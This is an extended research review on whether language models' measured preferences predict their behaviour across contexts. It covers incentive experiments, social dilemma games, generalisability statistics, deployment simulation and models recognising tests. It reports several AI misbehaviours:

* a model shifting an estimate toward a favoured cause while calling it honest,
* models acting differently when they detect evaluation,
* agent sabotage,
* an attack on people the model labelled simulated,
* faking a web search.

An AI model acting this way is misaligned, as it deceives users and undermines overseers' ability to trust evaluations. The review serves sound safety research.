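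In the earlier test with software records, the model answered the preference question after the repair task, not as part of it, and its utilities stayed highly correlated. This could mean that a task changes a model's choices only when the choice goes into what it is writing, which would support the objection. But the contrast with the writing tasks may instead come from the measures. The correlation between writing tasks was also very high over the whole list of outcomes, and the shifts were visible only within categories.

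Trhlik and colleagues repeated the country experiment on Llama-3.3-70B with a prompt that still mentioned the Reddit post or news article but allowed only a bare answer. The number of significant differences rose from 22 to 41 of 60, partly because the answers were more consistent. The task affected the model's choice even when it had no post or article to write, which suggests that the shifts did not come only from writing in character, though the mention of Reddit could still have led the model to give a typical user's opinion.

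In a 2026 Anthropic report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, the model's preferences shifted substantially depending on who was asking and how. The test covered one narrow scenario, but changing the questioner doesn't obviously give the model a new author to imitate.

The objection is weaker if it implies that the neutral answers are the genuine ones. In the neutral version, the models' reasoning was formal and heavily hedged, and read more like a school essay than a vlog. If the Reddit answers are those of an imagined Reddit user, the neutral answers may be those of an imagined essayist or a polite assistant. A forced choice with no surrounding task is also an odd situation, since few people use a language model that way.

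Knowing whether the preferences in a model's Reddit post are its own or those of the author it is imitating doesn't help predict its future Reddit posts, but it does help predict what the model will do when it manages a budget, where there may be no author to imitate. Asking the model, after it has finished the post, to choose for itself and not for the author could reveal more. But the request would create another context, and the model's answer may not match what it does when it has to act.

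### What the two accounts predict

If the objection is right, the change is in what Armstrong and Mindermann call the planner. The model always has the same aim, such as producing a convincing text, and its answers vary because convincing texts vary. This is close to Hertwig and Gigerenzer's account of people. A fixed rule like "say what the writer of such a text would say" would produce northern favourites in one task and southern ones in another. This can be tested, because the shifts should then follow the opinions in real vlogs, Reddit posts and news articles.

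On the utility account, the model weighs outcomes in every task, but the weights differ between tasks. Writing a vlog, for example, might raise the value the model places on everything to do with southern countries. Preferences should then be coherent within each task, and outcomes that share a feature should rise or fall in value together when the task changes. The amounts at stake should also matter, because a large enough reward should outweigh almost any change in the weights.

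Both accounts can explain why choices about world events were so stable. Writers of every kind agree that nuclear war is terrible, and an outcome with an extremely low utility will stay at the bottom even if the weights change somewhat. The success of fitted utilities on new pairs doesn't show which account is right either, since prospect theory reproduced up to 95% of the choices of simulated agents that were using heuristics. The clearest sign of a simple rule is that, under a deadline, the small Qwen3 model's choices depended on an option's position but not on the size of the reward. This may be better evidence of a small model's limits than of how larger models choose.

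None of these studies compared the two accounts directly. Trhlik and colleagues fitted a separate set of utilities to each of the five tasks, about 500 numbers for each language model, with no rule for how the utilities would change in a sixth task. A fair comparison would use some of the tasks to estimate two rules, one for how the weights change and one for imitating authors, and then test how well each predicts choices in a task not used to estimate them. The 1.2 million choices are public, so anyone could try this by estimating the rules from four of the tasks and testing them on the fifth.

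## Whether measured preferences predict what language models do

When a language model chooses to save 1,000 people rather than one in a forced-choice test, the choice is hypothetical. To learn whether the preference affects the model's other behaviour, a researcher has to measure it in one situation and look for its effects in another, where the model is doing a task and isn't being asked what it prefers.

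### Preferred outcomes as rewards

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) used language models' preferred outcomes as rewards for good work. A person who would much rather have €1,000 than a mug should work harder for the money. A language model should also work harder for an outcome it prefers, if its preferences motivate it as a person's do.

Zhou and Ackerman asked seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and two versions of Qwen, to choose between many pairs of outcomes, and fitted Thurstonian utilities to each model's answers, as Mazeika and colleagues had done. The outcomes were political policies and various numbers of lives saved, where the lives belonged to people of different religions or nationalities, or to animals. On average, the utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices in pairs left out of the fitting. Some of these pairs were probably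 easy, since models usually prefer saving 1,000 people of one religion to saving one person of another. But the utilities also predicted 92.1% of the choices between policies, which involved no numbers of lives.

Each model then wrote persuasive essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three other language models compared the two entries without seeing what the sponsor had promised.

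When the judges picked a winner, they chose the entry written for the preferred outcome 51.2% of the time (95% interval: 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage for the preferred outcome. The judges called more than half of the 8,400 comparisons a tie, so even if the true rate were 53.6%, the entry written for the preferred outcome would have won only about 25% of all comparisons and lost about 21%.

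A result like this could simply mean that the judges cannot recognise better writing, so Zhou and Ackerman changed other parts of the prompt:

| Difference between the two prompts | Version whose wins are counted | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high or low | High | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Request for maximum effort, or no request | Request | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
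| Model described as "world-class" or "skilled" | World-class | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome, or no outcome | Harmful | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The researchers told the model how important the competition was and asked it to take as much care as it could. This request for effort improved the entries in 25 of the 28 combinations. The harmful outcomes included research on biological weapons to use against particular ethnic groups. The figure for harmful outcomes excludes cases in which the model refused to write an entry.

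### What the controls exclude

Asking for effort showed that the models could write better entries and that the judges could recognise them. The differences could also be measured without the judges. For example, reports on technical failures were about 66 words longer when the prompt asked for effort. Zhou and Ackerman tracked 59 features of the texts, and 88% of them moved in the direction the judges liked when the prompt asked for effort, compared with 53% when it offered a preferred outcome.

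The models could write better than they did under the standard prompt, since entries written in response to the effort request easily beat the standard ones. But when Zhou and Ackerman compared entries written for highly ranked outcomes with entries written under the standard prompt, those for highly ranked outcomes won only 48.6% of the time. Letting the models reason before they wrote their essays made no difference either.

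A larger gap in utility between the two outcomes did not reliably produce a larger gap in quality, as it should have if the rewards were merely too similar to matter. Only the 10% of comparisons with the largest utility gaps stood out, with a win rate of 57.3%. According to *do llms have desires*, Ackerman's post about the experiment, this came entirely from the policies. It seemed to reflect worse work for policies the models ranked very low, not better work for those they ranked high.

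One reader of the post suggested that the models could tell the competition was fake. Ackerman replied that their reasoning rarely showed suspicion, and that their work had changed when the same kind of prompt mentioned harmful outcomes. The second reply is weaker than it looks, because a model trained not to help with weapons may write worse whenever a prompt mentions them, whether or not it believes the sponsor is real.

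Zhou and Ackerman didn't measure the models' utilities for the harmful outcomes, but each of the seven models would probably have ranked biological weapons last. A model's ranking may therefore predict poor work on the outcomes at the very bottom, even if it doesn't predict how well the model works on the rest.

Further tests on mathematics and programming found no effect of preferred outcomes, but they add little evidence. The models solved 57.7% of LiveCodeBench programming problems with a preferred outcome at stake, 59.5% with a dispreferred one and 57.3% with none. A strong request for effort had not raised scores on LiveCodeBench either, so the test was unlikely to detect the effect of a weaker motive.

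Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent preferences in a choice test are not evidence that those preferences affect behaviour in other contexts. Their experiment is good evidence that the models they tested don't write better for outcomes they prefer, but preferences might still affect other kinds of behaviour.

### Advice, refusals and accuracy

A cashier may care a lot about which charity her shop supports and still count the takings just as carefully whichever charity gets the profits. Her preference is more likely to show when a customer asks her where to donate.

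Training could have a similar effect on a language model. Companies reward their models for answering well whatever the subject, which may leave little connection between what a model prefers and how well it performs. Another reader of Ackerman's post raised this possibility, and also asked whether the models were already performing at their limit. The comparison with the standard prompt shows that they were not, but a model with room to improve could still have learned to treat every user's cause alike.

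In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) looked at advice as well as quality. They asked five leading models, which the paper does not name, to choose between 72 possible donation recipients. In new conversations, a user then asked the models which of two recipients to support. The models' advice followed their preferences very closely, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. When the user had $100,000 to divide among 36 recipients, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91.

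The models also refused more often to advise on recipients they ranked low. Slama and colleagues counted how many times they had to repeat a question before they got a usable answer, and this count correlated with the preference ranking at 0.57 to 0.83. In three of the models, nearly all refusals for highly ranked recipients described the donation as a personal decision, but only 51–61% of refusals for low-ranked recipients did, and many of the rest appealed to neutrality.

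The results for accuracy were mixed. Slama and colleagues gave the models yes/no questions about short passages and told them that correct answers would win money for a named recipient. Two models answered more accurately for recipients they preferred, one did the opposite, and two showed no clear relationship. In the model with the strongest effect, accuracy rose only from 88.9% for its least preferred recipients to 89.5% for its most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. The rank correlation of 0.64 shows that accuracy tended to rise with preference, but doesn't measure the size of the increase.

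On harder tasks, which involved searching the web or solving cybersecurity problems, preferences had no detectable effect. Slama and colleagues compared only ten recipients per model on these tasks and warn that they could have missed a small effect.

The paper offers two possible explanations for the contrast between advice and accuracy. Training for helpfulness may suppress the preferences, in which case they could reappear where that training is weaker or the task is ambiguous. Or the preferences may be associations learned from text, strong enough to affect how a model orders a list but too weak to change how it does a task. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

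The strong result for advice also comes from a task similar to the one used to measure preferences, since "Which should I donate to?" is close to "Which do you prefer?" The prompt told the model that the user understood the decision to be subjective, which Slama and colleagues acknowledge may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences.

### Answers that are hard to check

Preferences can also affect answers that are supposed to be neutral. In an experiment in *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), a user asked models for the most accurate possible estimate of a quantity, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user added that the estimate would settle a bet, with money going to a good or a bad cause depending on whether the estimate was above a threshold. Most models gave different estimates depending on which side of the threshold helped the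 good cause.

In one case, the good cause would get the money if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 first estimated 54 million, then revised its assumptions several times and ended at 36 million. Its summarised reasoning repeatedly described the latest number as honest.

One experiment by Betley and colleagues tests whether a preference measured elsewhere predicts behaviour. They asked models how much they liked various leisure activities and then, in a separate conversation, asked them to pick at random between two activities for a user who wanted a tiebreaker. The GPT and Gemini models and some of the Claude models more often picked the activity they had rated higher. The giraffe experiment doesn't test this, because Betley and colleagues inferred the models' moral values from the estimates themselves.

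Preferences may have affected the estimates of giraffe spots and the random picks because an estimate can move by several million without anyone noticing, and a random pick has no wrong answer. When the incentive is to write a better essay, a model can act on its preference only by doing better work. But Betley and colleagues also report an exploratory experiment that does not quite fit this pattern, in which models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

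A model's preferences may also affect which tasks it takes on. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, let 20 models choose between two tasks and then made them start the one they chose. The models chose the shorter of two versions of a task more often when the work was tedious, such as alphabetizing words, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. They also avoided questions whose honest answer the user would not want to hear. Based on the fitted scores, a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one about one time in seven.

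These choices determined what work the models had to do next, whereas a choice between cures and kayaks had no consequence for them. But they don't show how well the models would do a tedious task if a user offered no alternative.

### Three games with the same ingredients

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model's values in one situation predict its actions in another when several values conflict. They used three games that economists call social dilemmas, because what is best for one player can be bad for both. A language model played each game with a partner for one to five rounds. In every round, both players received 10 tokens and chose a number from 0 to 10:

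- In the public goods game, the number is how many tokens to contribute. A contributed token returns less than one token to the player who gave it, but the two players together gain.
- In the collective-risk game, players again contribute tokens. If their joint contribution is below a threshold, both may lose part of what they kept.
- In the common-pool game, the number is how much effort to put into harvesting a shared resource. Each unit of effort earns less when the players harvest more in total, and the resource collapses if they take too much.

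Each game also had an environmental outcome, which the prompt reported separately from the tokens. This made it possible to use one utility function for all three:

U = { material · [(1 − altruism) · X + altruism · Y] − equality · |X − Y| + environment · E } / 10

X is the model's total earnings, Y is its partner's total earnings and E is the environmental outcome. The material weight, the environment weight and the absolute value of the equality weight add up to 1. Altruism, which is between 0 and 1, is the partner's share of the material weight. A negative equality weight means the player likes large gaps in earnings.

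Suppose a contributed token returns 0.5 to the model and 0.8 to its partner, so the model loses 0.5 by contributing. If all its weight is on money, it will contribute when its altruism is above about 0.38. If it has no altruism but half its weight is on the environment, it will contribute when each token improves the environment by more than 0.5. The contribution alone doesn't show which of these motives the model has. But if contributing harms the environment, only the altruistic model will still contribute. Abels and colleagues varied the environmental effect and other details across 500 scenarios for each game to separate the motives.

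### Separating values from planning and error

A player's choices also depend on how well it plans. Suppose the partner in the same game copies the model's contribution from the previous round. A selfish model that looks ahead will contribute a token in every round but the last, because each contribution loses it 0.5 now but gains it 0.8 in the next round. A selfish model that considers only the current round will contribute nothing. An observer who ignored planning would wrongly conclude that the forward-looking model was altruistic.

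Abels and colleagues therefore combined the utility function with five parameters for how a player decides, and called the result the Preference-Behavior Model. The discount factor is how much later rounds count. The planning parameter is the probability that the player considers only the current round. Precision has the same role as in the softmax rule, and the repetition parameter raises or lowers the chance of choosing the same number as last time. The lapse rate is the probability that the player picks a number at random. The probability of choosing a number a is

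P(a) = (1 − lapse) · [(1 − short) · P_full(a) + short · P_one(a)] + lapse / 11

Here "short" is the planning parameter, P_full is the softmax probability for a player who considers all the remaining rounds, and P_one is the probability for a player who considers only the current round. Both probabilities include the effect of repetition. Suppose a far-sighted player would contribute four tokens 70% of the time and a short-sighted one 10% of the time. With a planning parameter of 0.25 and a lapse rate of 0.11, the formula gives a probability of about 50% for contributing four tokens.

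To fit the model, Abels and colleagues multiplied the probabilities of all the observed choices under each candidate set of parameters. They combined the result with prior assumptions that favour players who look ahead and seldom make mistakes.

These priors are the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer needs to separate an agent's reward from its planner. Abels and colleagues accept that estimating both together does not guarantee a unique answer. A low contribution could still come from a lack of concern for the partner, short-sightedness or a low discount factor.

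### Generous answers and selfish play

Abels and colleagues compared the values they inferred from the games with values inferred from 15 elicitation tests. They designed five of the tests themselves. The other ten were established tests, including the choices that Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk had given to students. Each test asked for one-off decisions, such as how to divide money with someone who had no say. The language models were Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B.

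Without instructions about what to value, all three models weighted their own material payoff and the other person's about equally in the elicitation tests, but their altruism was close to zero in the games. A player who weights both payoffs equally would give up five tokens so that its partner could gain six, while a player with no altruism wouldn't give up even one, however much its partner stood to gain.

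The environment also mattered less in the games than in the elicitation tests. Its weight was high in the tests for all three models, but close to zero in the common-pool game for all three and in the public goods game for Muse and Qwen. The equality weight was close to zero everywhere.

Poor planning cannot explain this difference. In the last round of a game there are no later rounds to plan for, so Abels and colleagues used the parameters from the elicitation tests to predict choices in that round alone. In every game, each model earned more for itself than these parameters predicted. In the public goods game, the parameters predicted fairly balanced earnings, but Muse and Qwen mostly kept their tokens.

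The partner still earned a substantial amount in the other two games, because contributing enough to avoid a collective loss protects both players, and harvesting with restraint raises the return on everyone's effort. Someone who watched only those games could easily have concluded that the models cared about their partners.

The difference does not necessarily mean the models' values changed. The game prompts included the rule the partner would follow, and a player may have less reason to care about the earnings of a partner that follows a script. Every decision in the games also involved a conflict between several values, while many of the elicitation tests isolated one or two. Abels and colleagues say that further experiments would have to vary the number of competing aims separately from the way the prompt presents them.

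### Telling the models what to value

The models could play generously when instructed to. Abels and colleagues wrote 24 personas describing a player's priorities in ordinary language, 23 of which corresponded to particular weights in the utility function. The weights inferred from the models' choices broadly followed the intended weights, with correlations of 0.92 in the collective-risk game, 0.89 in the public goods game, 0.87 in the common-pool game and 0.83 in the elicitation tests.

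| Parameter | Intended value | Average in the games | Average in elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism | 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Altruism | 1 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Material weight | 1 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Environment weight | 0 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Environment weight | 1 | 0.76 | 0.95 |

The last row does not show how much the results differed between games. For the persona that cared only about the environment, the average environment weight was 0.879 in the public goods game and 0.985 in the collective-risk game, but only 0.423 in the common-pool game. A user who had given a model this persona and checked its behaviour only in the first two games would have greatly overestimated the environment weight in the third.

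Abels and colleagues suggest that the instruction may have affected choices less in some games, that some games may distinguish poorly between the weights, or that their model may describe some choices badly. The common-pool game could have the second problem, because restraint there can both protect the resource and raise the player's own earnings.

Intermediate priorities were harder to recover. Across the games, personas with intended material weights of one third and one half had almost the same average estimates, 0.471 and 0.484. Personas seem to control which value comes first much better than how much of one thing a model will trade for another.

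### Similar games and unlike situations

Abels and colleagues next used all the parameters fitted in one game, unchanged, to predict choices in another. They compared these predictions with those of an ideal player that had exactly the weights the persona was meant to have and almost always chose the best action. The fitted parameters usually predicted the model's choices at least as accurately as the ideal player did. This was true of every transfer to the collective-risk game, but the fitted parameters were slightly less accurate for Qwen in transfers to the common-pool game and for Muse in transfers from the common-pool game to the public goods game.

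The fitted parameters also gave more accurate probabilities than the ideal player, which was easy to beat on this measure. The usual score penalises a prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual choice. If the ideal player gives a choice a probability of 0.1% and the fitted model gives it 20%, the penalties are 6.9 and 1.6, so a few unexpected choices can decide the comparison. However, in every transfer from the common-pool game to the public goods game, the fitted model's predictions matched the overall earnings and environmental results less closely than the ideal player's did.

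Across the personas, the weights inferred in one game generally correlated with those inferred in another about as strongly as the intended weights did. The environment and material weights from the elicitation tests were usually less closely related to those in the games.

A model's choices in one game can help predict its choices in another, even though its answers in elicitation tests do not reliably predict either. Similarly, a person might give a stranger half of an imaginary €10 in a questionnaire but play every card game to win, so her play in one card game would predict her play in the next better than the questionnaire would. Even between games, though, prediction can fail. Blanco and colleagues found that people's parameters from two games predicted individuals' choices in other games rather poorly.

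The transfer is not strong evidence of stable values within the models, for two reasons. First, the predictions were for models playing the 23 personas, and the prompt for every game included the persona's instructions. If a model is told in both games that the environment matters most to it, its consistency may come from the instructions. Second, Abels and colleagues carried over the parameters for planning, repetition and error along with the values, so the values may explain only part of the predictions' success.

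The null result for writing quality is also compatible with these findings. In the games, a model acts on a value by picking a number, and the prompt explains how that number affects each player's earnings and the environment. In Zhou and Ackerman's competition, a model could act on a value only by writing better. Slama and colleagues found the same contrast within the same five models, whose preferences predicted which recipient they recommended but hardly affected how accurately they answered questions.

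Abels and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only short games with partners whose rules the models knew, and used only one description of each game and one wording of each persona. If a model had to guess how its partner would behave, an observer could mistake a wrong guess for a difference in values. Describing the games differently might also change the results, since Trhlik and colleagues found that the surrounding task shifted many of a model's choices.

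All three games also state what each option does to other people and the environment, but most tasks that people give to language models don't. A model that drafts a contract or plans a company's purchases has to recognise that its choices affect others or the environment before any weight it puts on their interests can change what it does. Because the games state these effects, they don't test whether a model would notice them.

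## What can be concluded about an AI system from a limited set of contexts

Suppose a company wants a language model to choose its suppliers. An evaluator gives the model 200 trial orders, and every time it picks a supplier with a safety certificate over an uncertified one that charges 5% less. He has to decide whether the model will also protect people's safety when it buys other goods, at other prices, with nobody checking. He would test this differently depending on whether he accepted the heuristic account or the utility account.

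### Looking for cues

If the model follows a simple rule, the evaluator needs to find the cue that triggers it. He can change one feature of an order at a time, for example by listing the suppliers in a different order, moving the certificate to an attachment, or giving the uncertified supplier the better accident record. If the model still picks the certified supplier when the uncertified one has the better accident record, it is responding to certificates and not to danger. He should then expect it to overpay for certified cushions and to ignore risks in industries that have no certificates.

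This method works only for cues the evaluator thinks of. Twenty features that are each present or absent can be combined in more than a million ways, and some rules show up only in certain combinations. For instance, the small Qwen3 model that mostly chose by the position of the options did so only when the prompt set a deadline.

The software around a model can also change a cue without the evaluator noticing. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave six leading models safety questions directly and through scaffolds, which are programs that organise a model's work on a task. One scaffold split each question into parts for several copies of the model and usually dropped the multiple-choice options. The models' average safety score fell by 7.3 percentage points. Separately, switching between multiple-choice and open questions changed most scores by about 5 to 20 points. Gringras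 had to mark the two formats differently, so these changes do not mean that the models had become more or less safe. An evaluator who saw only the final scores could have mistaken the effects of the missing options for a difference in the models' values.

### Measuring trade-offs

On the utility account, the evaluator should measure how much the model will pay for safety and how that amount changes with the situation. Suppose that when goods can take four weeks to arrive, the model pays up to €400 extra to avoid a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident, and up to €4,000 to avoid a 1 in 100 chance. Both amounts imply that avoiding an accident is worth €400,000 to the model. If that value falls to €200,000 when the goods must arrive in two weeks, the evaluator might propose that it is proportional to the time available. He would then predict €100,000 for a one-week deadline and check this with new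 orders.

Varying the price also helps distinguish the two accounts. A model that weighs safety against money should accept the uncertified supplier once the saving is large enough, but a model that only checks for a certificate should not.

An evaluator's account of a model's values can fit every measured trade-off and still omit the most important feature. If every accident in the trial orders would have hurt customers, the evaluator has learned nothing about how the model weighs injuries to a supplier's workers. The measured trade-offs may not hold for the same orders in another task, since Trhlik and colleagues found that exchange rates between outcomes shifted with the surrounding task. The evaluator could also mistake a failure to notice a danger for a lack of concern, as an observer could with the cashier who missed the forgotten change at lunchtime.

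### Shard theory

In both kinds of test, the evaluator has to guess which features of a context matter. In 2022, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed that the features that matter depend on how a mind has learned. According to a later post, *shard theory is it true for humans*, they described human values as "sets of contextually activated heuristics".

In Pope and Turner's example, a baby drinks some juice and enjoys it, which strengthens whatever its brain did just before. The baby learns to grab a juice pouch, then to move around to find one, and eventually to work out where one might be. They call the resulting group of learned responses a shard. The shard influences the baby's decisions when something brings juice to mind, and has little effect otherwise. Developers often train AI systems by reinforcement too, so the systems might acquire values in the same way.

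In this theory, cues activate a shard as they would a heuristic, but the active shards count for or against each option, like the terms of a utility function. Suppose training has given the purchasing model one shard that favours certified suppliers with a strength of 2, and another that favours cheap ones with a strength of 1.5. If an order for medicines activates them at 90% and 40%, the certified supplier wins by 1.8 to 0.6. If an order for office chairs activates them at 20% and 90%, the cheap one wins by 1.35 to 0.4. An evaluator who knew that the model's trainers had rewarded caution mainly in medical tasks could have expected this difference.

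Critics of shard theory have asked for a mathematical description of shards and for predictions that could prove the theory wrong. Its defenders reply that researchers can test its assumptions, such as the claim that the brain learns by reinforcement. They accept that experiments on people are difficult, because a person's shards would depend closely on past rewards that researchers can rarely reconstruct. The theory should be easier to test on AI systems, because developers can keep records of their training.

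Another objection is that twin studies suggest people inherit part of the variation in their biases, while Pope and Turner attribute many biases to learning. A reader of *shard theory is it true for humans* thought the theory was right about very basic reinforcement learners, but wondered whether larger systems that operate for longer might develop higher-level goals. If so, an evaluator would find less variation between contexts than the theory predicts. Language models also learn a lot from predicting text before any reinforcement begins, and the example of the baby and the juice does not cover that stage.

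### Many trials or many contexts

Without a reliable theory of which features matter, an evaluator can still sample many contexts and see how much the results vary. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out the statistics for this in 1972 and called them generalisability theory. Suppose the evaluator gives several AI systems the same tests, and wants to know how well the differences between their average scores would hold up in other contexts of the same kind. The generalisability coefficient is

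G = V_s / (V_s + V_sc / c + V_e / n)

V_s is the variance between systems in their average behaviour over all the contexts that matter. V_sc is the system-by-context variance, which is high if, for example, one system is more cautious with medicines and another is more cautious with money. V_e is the error variance, which is how much results differ across repeated trials of the same system in the same context. There are c contexts and a total of n trials for each system. A coefficient near 1 means the differences between scores reflect lasting differences between the systems, and a coefficient near 0 means they reflect mostly chance and the choice of contexts.

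If all three variances are 1, the evaluator can use 100 trials per system in very different ways:

| Contexts | Trials in each context | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.98 |

A million trials in one context would not raise the coefficient above 0.50, because repeating a test does not reduce the variance between contexts. He should still run at least some tests more than once, because with a single trial per context he cannot tell whether an odd result came from the context or from chance. For this reason, *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a paper on benchmarks scored by language models, uses three runs of each test.

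The coefficient above is for comparing systems. To decide whether one system meets a fixed standard, the evaluator also has to allow for contexts that are harder for every system. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) gives a second version of the formula for this, which adds the variance between contexts, divided by the number of contexts, to the denominator. If that variance is also 1, the first two coefficients in the table fall to 0.33 and 0.83.

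In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) applied the theory to language models' preferences about 15 outcomes, such as being shut down or losing their memory between conversations. He asked about each outcome in five ways, including forced choices and direct questions about exchange rates, and repeated each measurement five times. The contexts were the ways of asking, and the coefficient measured how well differences between the models' preferences would hold under other ways of asking.

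With one trial of one method of asking, the coefficient was 0.051. Five trials of one method would raise it only to 0.096, while five trials of each of the five methods gave 0.348. Hung calculated that doubling the number of trials would raise that last figure to 0.378, and doubling the number of methods would raise it to 0.516. Reaching 0.80 would take about 38 methods. Adding near-copies of a test would not help much, because similar methods gave similar answers. Forced choices, however, were almost unrelated to one of the other methods and slightly negatively related to another.

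The average also hides large differences between outcomes. The coefficient was 0.894 for a question about human oversight of AI, but zero for the deletion of a model's weights. These figures come from only five models, because Hung had to drop three of the original eight, including Claude, for giving too many unusable answers. Even so, they are a reason not to publish a model's preferences without saying how the model was asked about them.

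Measurements inside models have given similar results. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) reports a coefficient of 0.018 for a number read from models' internal activity. The coefficient would rise to only 0.021 with unlimited test questions, but to 0.541 with unlimited different surrounding prompts.

The coefficient can be hard to estimate. Gringras obtained 0.251 for a combined safety score from four benchmarks, but with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. Six models give little information about how much models differ in general. The results also varied between models. On a benchmark of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, the scaffold that dropped the answer options lowered one model's safety score by 16.8 points and raised another's by 18.8, so the average effect would not have helped anyone choose between those two models.

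### Contexts outside the sample

The formula assumes the evaluator drew contexts at random from those that matter. If he tests a model in ten kinds of conversation and gets a coefficient of 0.90, the figure applies to other conversations of those kinds, but not to a version of the model that can spend money, because the sample could not have included such a context. Bellot and colleagues showed that even complete data from one environment may not rule out any of an agent's possible decisions after the environment changes.

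For a new model with familiar uses, a developer can sample contexts from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They took the beginnings of conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved in each of 20 ways. After the release, they compared these predictions with what the new model did with real users.

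Across three releases, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half from one model to the next, the predicted direction was right 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, the predictions were no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. The largest error was for using the web browser as a calculator while appearing to have searched for the answer. Williams and colleagues predicted this in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, and it occurred in 35.2. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated setting and the real one.

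Even a perfect simulation would miss most very rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of 1 million has about a 10% chance of containing it. Past conversations also cannot include uses that only the new model makes possible. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend keeping traditional tests, which deliberately put a model in difficult situations.

### The test as a context

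The shop owner who saw his cashier run after a customer knew only how she behaved while he was watching. Safety tests have the same weakness if a language model can distinguish them from ordinary use. An evaluator could then vary many other features of the context and still observe the model only in situations it can recognize as tests.

Researchers say a model recognises a test if it classifies or describes the situation as one. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of tests and of real use and asked which were which. They scored each model by how often it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 50%. The scores ranged from 76% to 89%, and newer models did better than older ones from the same company. Joe Needham and colleagues had reported scores of up to 83% in 2025.

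Ordinary safety tests may be even easier to recognise. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it labelled at least 98.9% of records from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of records from real conversations. The traditional tests often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. For simulated conversations based on real ones, the rate was close to that for real conversations.

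A model that can recognise a test when asked may not mention it unprompted. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that 11 of 15 models treated the task as a test in under 5% of their written reasoning in every condition. But Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training.

A model may distinguish tests from real use even if its answers don't show it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* that the internal activity of six models differed between test prompts and real ones, although no model showed signs of recognising a test in more than about 6% of its answers. The difference in internal activity hardly predicted which answers would show those signs.

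It is less clear whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites 2025 experiments that altered models' internal activity to increase or decrease how much they treated a situation as a test. This changed how safely the models behaved, but the size and direction of the change differed between models. Models that said they had recognised a test also tended to behave more safely. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that remarks about being tested make little difference to what reasoning models do, and another that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

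Tests can make a model look better or worse than it is. A model may behave well because it thinks its conduct is being tested, or badly because it concludes that no real person can be hurt. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) reports that sabotage by Google's Gemini agents fell almost to zero when researchers made the tests more realistic and encouraged misbehaviour less.

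During a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) security test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack people who had nothing to do with the test, after describing them as simulated. AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in a simulation. The model often went ahead with the attack even in versions where it said, when asked separately, that this would harm real people. An evaluator who relied on those answers would have badly misjudged what the model did in the middle of a long task. Newer Anthropic models misbehaved less, but they also recognised the test more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not be confident that the models' values had improved.

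Suppose a model shows no misbehaviour in 1,000 tests. If it never recognised a test, the evaluator could be 95% confident that the model's rate of misbehaviour is below about 0.3%. If it recognised 95% of the tests and always behaves well when it recognises one, only 50 tests were informative, and the rate in ordinary use could be as high as 6%. In an extreme case, recognition could make a whole set of tests uninformative. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator who declined to assess a leading model because the model so often said that it was being tested.

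The inference can still hold when a model thinks it is being tested, however. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes clues in the task from clues in an unrealistic environment. Real users also try models out and ask for help with homework, so a model will sometimes mistake an ordinary request for a test. If the same kinds of task occur in testing and in use, the model will respond to them similarly in both. Clues such as an implausible file system are a bigger problem because they disappear when the model is released.

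### Contexts that training links together

An AI system's behaviour in one context sometimes helps predict its behaviour in another. For example, a language model's choices in one social dilemma helped Abels and colleagues predict its choices in another. Knowing how the developers trained the system helps identify which contexts are linked.

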